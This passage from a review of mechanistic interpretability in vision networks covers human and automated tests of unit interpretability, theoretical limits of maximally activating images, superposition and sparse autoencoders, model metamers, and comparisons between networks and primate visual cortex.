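Units in larger networks might have clearer meanings, because there are more units to share the features among. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by giving the forced-choice task to more than 1,900 crowd workers. They collected over 130,000 responses for 767 units in nine networks, and about 76,000 of these responses passed all the quality checks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images.

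Size made no practical difference to accuracy with natural references, which was around 80% for every network, and none of the newer networks beat GoogLeNet. Synthetic references helped less than photographs in every network where the team compared them. They helped more with a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than with the ordinary version, probably because the search had fewer noise-like patterns to exploit, but photographs were still much better for the resistant version.

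The team then made the task slightly harder for two versions of ResNet-50 by keeping the same references but drawing the test photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. In a set of a million photographs, about ten thousand would activate the unit more than such a photograph does. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and fell close to chance with synthetic ones. This is a more serious problem for the synthetic images than the comparison with photographs. It suggests that people who study them learn what the unit does at its extreme but little about its strong, less exceptional responses.

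### An automated score

Human experiments can cover only a tiny fraction of a network's units. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, the network trained to match human judgements of image similarity. For each test photograph, the program calculates Δ, its average similarity to the strongly activating references minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The estimated chance of a correct choice is

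p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)))

where Δ₊ belongs to the photograph that activates the unit more, Δ₋ belongs to the other one, and α sets how decisive the program is. If Δ₊ is 0.3, Δ₋ is −0.2 and α is 4, the exponent is −2 and p is 0.88. If the two photographs resemble the references equally, p is 0.5. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

These scores correlated with the human results of 2023 at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across units. The human scores are noisy, so even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.82 across units. The team also used the program to choose the untested units predicted to be easiest and hardest, 42 of each in each of two networks, and tested them with 236 new participants. People did best on the units with the highest scores and worst on those with the lowest.

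The team could then score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.54). During training, a ResNet-50's average score also declined as its accuracy improved, after first rising to about 0.93 after one pass through the training photographs. The team attributes this to networks first learning simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replacing them with more complicated ones.

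Nearly all these scores use photographs as references, because people had done better with them. They therefore measure how easily someone can understand a unit from photographs, and a high score doesn't mean the unit's optimised image is informative. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) extends the method to recordings of 168 neurons in the IT cortex of two monkeys.

### Pointing and naming instead of choosing

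More recent experiments have improved both the images and the tasks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a forced-choice experiment with 174 people, which compared MACO with older images and with no images in three networks. Both the kind of image and the network significantly affected how often people chose correctly. Görgün and colleagues tested their VITAL images on 58 people. In the hardest task, participants described an image in their own words without being told what it should show. Their descriptions of VITAL images were closer to the intended meaning than their descriptions of images from earlier methods, with a gap of more than 0.2 in median similarity. Both experiments help in choosing between visualisation methods, but they do not show whether people need visualisations when they already have photographs.

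Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the forced-choice task. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of a unit's range, which give almost no information about what the unit detects. Participants should then have been guessing, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. Participants could still use the weakly activating references to rule out one of the two test photographs.

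These new baselines reverse the order of the two networks. ResNet-50 scored 83% in 2023 and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ResNet-50 was 23 points above uninformed performance and ViT-B/32 was about 27 above. The automated score could also reflect the same shortcut, since it too uses the weakly activating references. Its close agreement with human scores can't rule this out, because the people may have taken the shortcut too.

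Colin and colleagues therefore replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. In one, participants click where they think a feature is active in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in a few words. Clicks are scored so that 0.5 means chance. For example, if a photograph's average activation falls at the 70th percentile of its pixels, a click at that percentile scores 0.5, a click at the 85th scores 0.75, and a click on the pixel with the highest activation scores 1.

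Researchers collected 13,400 usable responses from 377 people for six vision transformers. An ordinary transformer trained on labelled photographs, ViT-B, scored 86 out of 100 for clicks. Four newer networks of similar size, trained on much broader data for general use, scored between 71 and 80. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score for clicks, so people may not understand a feature that seems clear to them.

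The team concluded that a network's accuracy has little to do with how understandable it is, but they had only six networks, too few to support much of a conclusion. The correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and the click score was −0.48, which is not significant with six points but is close to the −0.54 across 835 networks. Participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs and nine heatmaps together for every feature, so the results don't show how much the synthetic image contributed.

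### Do optimised images take the same path as photographs?

A person might correctly guess a unit's class from an optimised image even if the network processes that image differently from photographs of the class. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), using the class units at the end of GoogLeNet because it is clear what those units should detect. If a visualisation for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats, such as any units for fur or paws.

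For each layer, they calculated a rank correlation between the activity produced by two images, which compares the order of the units from least to most active. They then rescaled the result:

similarity = (s − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s is the correlation between a visualisation and photographs of its class, s_same is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and s_diff that between photographs of different classes. For example, if s_same is 0.5, s_diff is 0.3 and s is 0.32, the similarity is 0.1. In that case, a visualisation of a cat resembles a photograph of a cat only slightly more than a photograph of a pizza does.

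The similarity was about 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Some rise near the end is almost inevitable, since the search maximised a unit in the last layer.

The mismatch in the middle layers, where units respond to patterns and parts of objects, is more damaging than the one in the early layers, because even a good visualisation might get colours and fine edges wrong. For these class units, the images are therefore poor evidence about how the network normally recognises the object. The result covers only one network and the visualisation method of 2017. VITAL would probably do better, but partly because it is designed to match the activity that photographs produce in several layers, which is close to what the test measures.

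*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* similarly treats its images for the face area as exaggerated "super-stimuli" rather than typical examples of what the area responds to, because their predicted effect is much larger than that of a face photograph.

Someone with access to a network can also alter its visualisations while leaving its behaviour on photographs almost unchanged, so Geirhos and colleagues advise outside auditors not to rely on the visualisations. They still consider them useful for exploring a network and suggesting hypotheses, which researchers should then test in other ways.

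### What the strongest image can't guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on any method based on the image that activates a unit most, however good that image looks. In their setup, a user knows this image, the image that activates the unit least, and both activations, and must predict the unit's activation for any other image. Each pixel can take any value between 0 and 1.

A user can always follow the trivial strategy of guessing halfway between the two extremes. If activations run from 0 to 1, this guess is never wrong by more than 0.5. By the main theorem, no strategy can guarantee a smaller worst-case error for general functions, or for neural networks in particular. For any unit, there is another possible unit that has the same two extreme images and activations but responds to other images in ways that make the user's predictions fail.

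For example, suppose a unit has a single input x, and the user knows that its response is lowest, at 0, when x = 0, and highest, at 1, when x = 1. The response could be x^10, which stays low for most of the range and is only 0.001 at x = 0.5. It could also be 1 − (1 − x)^10, which rises almost immediately and is 0.999 at x = 0.5. Both functions increase throughout the range, so knowing that the response never reverses direction doesn't distinguish them.

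A second theorem shows that the user can't even reliably tell whether a new image will produce a response nearer the maximum or the minimum. These limits also hold for networks trained in the usual way, by minimising errors on a data set, and for convex (bowl-shaped) functions. The user can predict more if they know that the response changes slowly enough between similar images, because an image close to the one that produces the strongest response must then also produce a high response. Wang and Ponce's finding that responses in monkeys fall away smoothly around evolved images provides roughly this kind of knowledge, but only near the peak.

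The limits apply even to a unit that takes a weighted sum of two pixels. Both 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ have a maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0), but for the image (1, 0), the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

This last case depends on limiting each pixel separately. If the limit were on total length instead, the best image would show the weights, and that image and the two extreme responses would together determine every other response. Changing the limit doesn't solve the problem for more complicated units.

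The theorems concern worst-case guarantees, so they don't imply that optimised images are usually misleading. People in the forced-choice experiments used the images to make predictions much better than chance. The theorems also assume that the user has only the two extreme images, so they don't apply to what researchers can learn by varying the image around its peak, showing drawn shapes or reading the network's weights.

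### When one unit detects several things

The image that most strongly activates a unit is especially misleading when the unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated patterns. For example, a unit might have an activation of about 10 for pattern A, about 9 for pattern B, and almost zero for anything else. If 20 photographs in a set of 100,000 contain A and 2,000 contain B, the optimised image will show A, but 99% of the strong responses will come from photographs containing B.

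Looking at the most effective photographs doesn't necessarily help, since the top nine would probably all show A too. But a photograph at the 99th percentile would show B, and someone who had learned from the references that the unit detects A would have no reason to choose it. Units like this could explain part of the drop in accuracy that Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2023 when they made the test photographs less extreme.

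They considered a version of this possibility and thought it unlikely, because the units' activations formed a single hump that tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak for the images that produced the strongest activations. But a single hump doesn't rule out two patterns. If responses to A vary between 7 and 13 and responses to B between 6 and 12, the two groups overlap almost completely. Looking at photographs from several levels of activation, not just the highest, is a more direct way to find B.

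A unit may respond to unrelated things because the network has more features to represent than it has units. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks deal with this by representing each feature as a pattern of activity across several units, and letting the patterns overlap. For example, two units can represent three features:

| Feature in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 0.5 |
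| B | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | −1 |

Unit 2 responds equally to A and B, so on its own it looks polysemantic, but the two units together distinguish the features. To detect A, a later unit can multiply the two activities by 0.87 and 0.5 and add the results. This gives about 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, and setting negative values to zero leaves a response only to A.

This arrangement is less accurate when features occur together. An image with both A and B produces activities of 0 and 1, and the detector for A then gives only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when each feature is rare, so that few are present at once.

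If this is how networks store features, units in wider layers should be easier to understand, because features have less need to share units. Zimmermann and colleagues found higher automated scores in wider layers, particularly among convolutional and linear ones, though they warn that width may be correlated with other differences, such as depth. The earlier result that larger networks are no easier to understand doesn't contradict this, since a network can grow by adding layers without getting wider.

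*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures polysemanticity automatically by checking whether the example images for a unit have several distinct meanings, and compares the results with human judgements. Here too, the result depends on the choice of examples. If they were only the few photographs that activate the unit most strongly, the unit that mostly responds to B would look like a clear detector of A.

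### Optimising for a direction instead of a unit

Under superposition, a single unit is the wrong target for an optimised image. The search can instead maximise a direction, a weighted sum of the activities in a layer:

f(x) = v · a(x)

Here a(x) is the list of activities that image x produces and v is the list of weights. The gradient method works as before, and a single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

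Maximising a unit and maximising a direction can produce quite different images. In the example with three features, a search that maximises unit 2 does best by including both A and B, because each adds 0.5. The resulting image might look like a strange hybrid. A search that maximises the direction for A avoids B, because adding B would lower the total from 1 to 0.5.

The difficulty is knowing which directions to use, since a layer with 768 units has infinitely many. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of them from the network's activity. It approximates the activity for each image, or each patch of an image, as

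a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where each d is a direction and each z is the strength of that feature. Training adjusts the directions so that the sum comes as close as possible to the real activity while most of the strengths stay at zero. In the example, an image of B needs two numbers to describe it in terms of units but only one in terms of features, so training favours the directions for A, B and C.

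Colin and colleagues used autoencoders with ten times as many features as the layer had units. For most of their networks, this meant 7,680 features, of which 38 could be active for each patch. They treat each feature as a single concept, but an autoencoder is only trained to reconstruct the activity accurately from a few features. A feature may therefore combine things that a person would separate, or capture only part of what a person would regard as one thing. Many of the features were also hard for people to locate or describe consistently, even with a MACO image, photographs and heatmaps.

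There is still little direct evidence that these features are easier to understand than units in vision networks. In a small exploratory comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference in their automated scores between a layer's original units and the features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder. The score may have missed a real improvement, because it is based mainly on the most and least effective photographs, where even a polysemantic unit can look consistent. Autoencoders did, however, recover the missing curve detectors in GoogLeNet. *Sparks of Explainability* suggests repeating its human experiment with directions instead of single units, which would test the idea more directly. It should include photographs that activate a feature only moderately, because an image optimised for a direction still shows only what activates that direction most.

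## Comparing brains and networks by their responses to synthetic images

A network can accurately predict a neuron's responses to photographs while responding to different features. Suppose a neuron responds only to rounded outlines, firing 10 spikes per second to an outline of strength 1, and that outlines and fur always occur together at equal strength in the photographs. A model that gives the outline a weight of 10 makes the same predictions as one that gives outline and fur weights of 5 each. Ridge regression, a common way to fit such models, penalises the sum of the squared weights, so it would favour the second model (5² + 5² = 50, while 10² = 100). An image with fur of strength 1 and no outline would reveal the error, because the model would predict 5 spikes per second and the neuron wouldn't respond.

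Photographs cover only a small region of image space, and researchers tend to fit and test a model on the same kind of image. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which evaluated 38 networks, notes that nobody knew how far such models' predictions extend to other kinds of image. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that hundreds of networks now predict responses in high-level visual cortex with correlations within 0.1 of one another, despite differing greatly in design and training. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) adds that when researchers adjust every model to fit the data, accuracy may no longer be a meaningful measure of similarity, even on new data. Images synthesised from a model can reveal differences between the models because they fall outside the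 region of image space where the models agree.

### Model metamers

A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity as a given photograph at one stage of a network, although its pixels may be quite different. For example, if a stage only adds two pixels, the images (3, 1) and (2, 2) both give 4, and no later stage can distinguish them. To make a metamer, a researcher starts with a noise image and uses gradient descent to change its pixels, reducing the difference between the activity it produces at that stage and the activity the photograph produces.

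Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers from ten object-recognition networks. People sorted each image into one of 16 categories, so chance was about 6%. Twenty-two people took part for the first five networks and 21 for the other five. They recognised fewer of the metamers made from later network stages and were near chance for the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified the metamers as accurately as the original photographs.

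Poor optimisation doesn't explain this, since the activity evoked by the metamer and the photograph usually correlated at close to 1. Four of the first five networks also ranked among the top eleven on a benchmark for predicting neural responses, the usual standard for judging models of the brain.

The group then changed the training or the search:

| Change | Effect on people's recognition of late-stage metamers |
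|---|---|
| Training without category labels | Still low |
| Training that reduces the preference for texture | No improvement |
| Training on images with random perturbations | Much less benefit than adversarial training |
| Adversarial training | Better, but still incomplete |
| Smoothness penalty in the search | Better, but less so than with adversarial training |

Adversarial training repeatedly alters the training images to mislead the network and teaches it to classify them correctly anyway. Across 25 networks trained this way, the amount of resistance a network gained to these alterations did not significantly predict how recognisable its metamers were (correlation 0.31).

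Much of the mismatch seems to be specific to each network. People had most trouble with metamers that other networks also failed to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) also supports this. It matched a photograph's activity in several networks at once, switching between them every few steps, and with a suitable search the late-stage metamers looked natural and were recognisable.

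The search method also affects which images are found. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to find images that ordinary networks respond to in the same way as a given photograph. Observer networks recognised its late-layer images far more often than they recognised metamers, even though the images were further from the original photographs. Noise-like metamers may therefore not be typical of a network's invariances. But a network that responds to noise as it does to a photograph still has an invariance that people lack, even if it responds in the same way to many recognisable images.

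Feather and colleagues tested people's judgements, not the responses of neurons. Still, any neuron model that takes its features from one layer must predict the same response to a photograph and its exact metamer at that layer. If the metamer looks like noise, the real neuron probably responds quite differently to the two images, and an experimenter could check this by showing both to a monkey.

### Small changes aimed at IT neurons

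Metamers test for large changes that a network ignores. The opposite test looks for tiny changes that have a large effect. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, measured a neuron's sensitivity as

s(x, ε) = max |r(x) − r(x + δ)| / σ

where r is the response to an image, δ is any change to the pixels with a total length below ε, and σ is the standard deviation of the responses to many unaltered images. Dividing by σ allows a comparison between spikes and the arbitrary numbers that a unit outputs.

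Changing one pixel from black to white is a change of length 1.73. In a 224 by 224 colour image, a change of length 10 spread evenly alters each pixel value by about 2.6% of the full range. People shown pairs of images detected a change of length 1 with 51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

The group recorded from 21 sites in one monkey's IT cortex. Each day, they used a model of the sites to compute the most effective changes to images, showed the monkey the altered and unaltered images, and retrained the model on the responses. The changes became more effective over the six days. At length 1, their effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last.

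Noise makes two measured responses differ even when the alteration has no effect, so averaging the absolute differences would overstate the sensitivity. Guo and colleagues avoided this by counting a difference as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's model had predicted, and as negative otherwise.

The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units near the end of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The sites may be more sensitive than measured, because the group could attack them only through an imperfect model but had full access to the networks' weights.

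Small changes to photographs from a site's least preferred category could also raise its response to the level for its preferred category. The change needed had an average length of 4.0. At length 10, the altered images drove 17 sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories. The figure of 216 is a category average, so the best single photograph might have produced a much stronger response. The altered images usually didn't look like the preferred category, which is more evidence against treating such sites as object detectors.

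Recognition seems puzzlingly stable if individual sites are this sensitive. Guo and colleagues suggest that the population of neurons, or a later area, may correct the errors, or that primate recognition is less robust than people assume.

### Which layer matches which brain area?

Previous studies found that early network layers best predict responses in early visual areas and later layers best predict responses in later ones. But photographs produce similar patterns in neighbouring layers. Two pictures of cats may evoke similar responses in both layer 5 and layer 6, so a brain area that also responds to them alike could match either layer.

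Peng, Norman and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain*, made a set of 16 images whose similarities to one another differ between the layers of a network. For example, images A and B might produce similar activity in one layer, and A and C in another. For each of 12 GoogLeNet layers, they correlated the activity for every pair of images, which gave 120 similarities per layer. They then correlated these lists of similarities between layers and changed the pixels to minimise the sum of the squared correlations. This brought the correlations between layers to around zero, far below those for photographs.

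Thirty people viewed the images in an fMRI scanner, up to 40 times each. The researchers compared the similarities in each small brain region with those in each layer, and tested the fit on a person whose data they had left out. Nine of the 12 layers matched some part of the cortex. The maps for different layers overlapped less than the maps made with photographs (p = 0.0018), but they showed no obvious progression from early to late areas.

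The missing progression could mean that photographs had made the correspondence look more orderly than it is. Peng and colleagues offer another explanation, that their abstract images contain no objects or scenes and therefore little that the later areas respond to.

The smaller overlap is also hard to interpret. The photograph data came from eight other people in a stronger scanner, and overlap depends on how much of the brain passes the significance threshold. Even unrelated maps share more of their area when they are larger, about half if each covers half the visual cortex and about a tenth if each covers a tenth.

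The group also reduced the overlap without new images. They took the responses to photographs, removed whatever the other 11 layers could explain, and tested the remaining layer on what was left. This gave about the same overlap as the synthetic images and restored a clear progression, but the maps varied between sets of photographs.

### Predicting the network from the neurons

All these comparisons start from the network. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) also measured how well neurons predict the network's units. If a network has one unit for outlines and another for fur, and the neurons respond only to outlines, the units can predict every neuron, but the neurons can't predict the fur unit.

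Their conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), describes recordings from 288 IT sites in two macaques that viewed 1,320 images during object discrimination tasks. The images were photographs and realistic synthetic pictures of ten kinds of object, and the study also used 300 outlines, drawings and other stylised versions, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the full study in March 2026.

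Networks that explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses often contained units that the neurons could not predict. This asymmetry appeared in AlexNet, ResNet, Inception and a vision transformer. The two monkeys' neurons, by contrast, predicted each other's responses about equally well.

Muzellec and Kar conclude that the networks use dimensions that are absent from IT. A simpler possibility is that neurons the electrodes missed carry the same information as the unpredictable units. The comparison between monkeys doesn't fully exclude this, because it uses two small, noisy samples of neurons, which may predict each other symmetrically whatever they leave out.

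The tenth of the units that best matched the neurons also predicted the performance of monkeys and 80 people on the recognition tasks better than the worst-matching tenth did. This strengthens the paper's interpretation, because a unit that matches neither the recorded neurons nor behaviour is less likely to have a counterpart in the brain that the recordings missed.

*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 networks and found that they predicted IT responses better when more of their dimensions also appeared in other networks (r = 0.74). *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes as a general standard that a model's internal activity should be as close to a brain's activity as one individual's is to another's.

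### What this implies for an MEI

Many MEIs for macaque neurons come from models that borrow features from a classification network. If some of those features have no counterpart in the neurons, the optimisation may add them to the image. Muzellec and Kar do not report this; it is an inference from the results on reverse predictivity.

The model that gives outline and fur equal weights shows how this could happen. Let a be the strength of the outline and b that of the fur, with contrast limited so that a² + b² is at most 4. The model's best image has about 1.4 of each, and the neuron fires 14 spikes per second to it. If the best photograph uses some of its contrast on the background and has only 1 of each, the neuron fires 10 spikes per second. The MEI therefore beats the photograph in the experiment, even though the neuron does not respond to fur and would fire 20 spikes per second to an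 outline of strength 2 with no fur.

Removing the fur and recording again would reveal the error. Researchers could also leave out the units that neurons predict poorly, make a new MEI and compare the old and new MEIs on the same cell. If the new image looks different but drives the cell harder, the discarded units were making the search less effective.

The risk probably varies between models. Muzellec and Kar compared networks with IT, while Willeke and colleagues used a middle layer of ResNet-50 for V4. Metamers from middle layers are generally more recognisable than those from late ones. The mouse models that learned their features from recordings don't use a classifier's features, though they can still make other errors. For models that do, the asymmetry adds to the circularity objection, because features shared by two classifiers need not be shared by the brain.

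### What successful control shows

The best argument for the models is that researchers can use them to control neurons. Bashivan and colleagues used a model to design images that drove V4 sites beyond their responses to natural images, as predicted. This would be unlikely to work with a model that had only learned which things occur together in photographs. The small changes used by Guo and colleagues are even stronger evidence, because the altered image remains almost identical to the original and its effect depends on details identified using the model. Shinkle and Lescroart found that control of human brain regions can also carry over to new individuals.

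These experiments show that the changes a model selects alter the neuron's response. They don't show that the neuron computes its response in the same way as the model, or that every feature in the model matters to the neuron. The experiments change only the image, but The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that researchers must measure and manipulate a system's component processes to establish a causal mechanism.

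Researchers can also try to control neural responses by degrees. Prince and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, using recordings from face patches in two macaques. They fitted both networks to responses to 800 photographs, and for many sites the two predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well. For the five most reliable sites, they altered ten photographs in 11 graded steps, from changes that should suppress the site to changes that should excite it.

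In the first monkey, the sites' responses had an average correlation with the intended steps of 0.86 for the adversarially trained network and 0.47 for the ordinary one. In the second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31. The ordinary network's images emphasised local textures such as hair, while the adversarially trained network's images emphasised the contours of the face. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that predicting brain responses well does not ensure control over them.

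On its own, the ordinary network's 0.47 could have looked like successful control. Prince and colleagues therefore also made "controversial" images, for which one network predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses. In a 2026 review described in the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte discuss such images as a general way to choose between models that fit existing data equally well.
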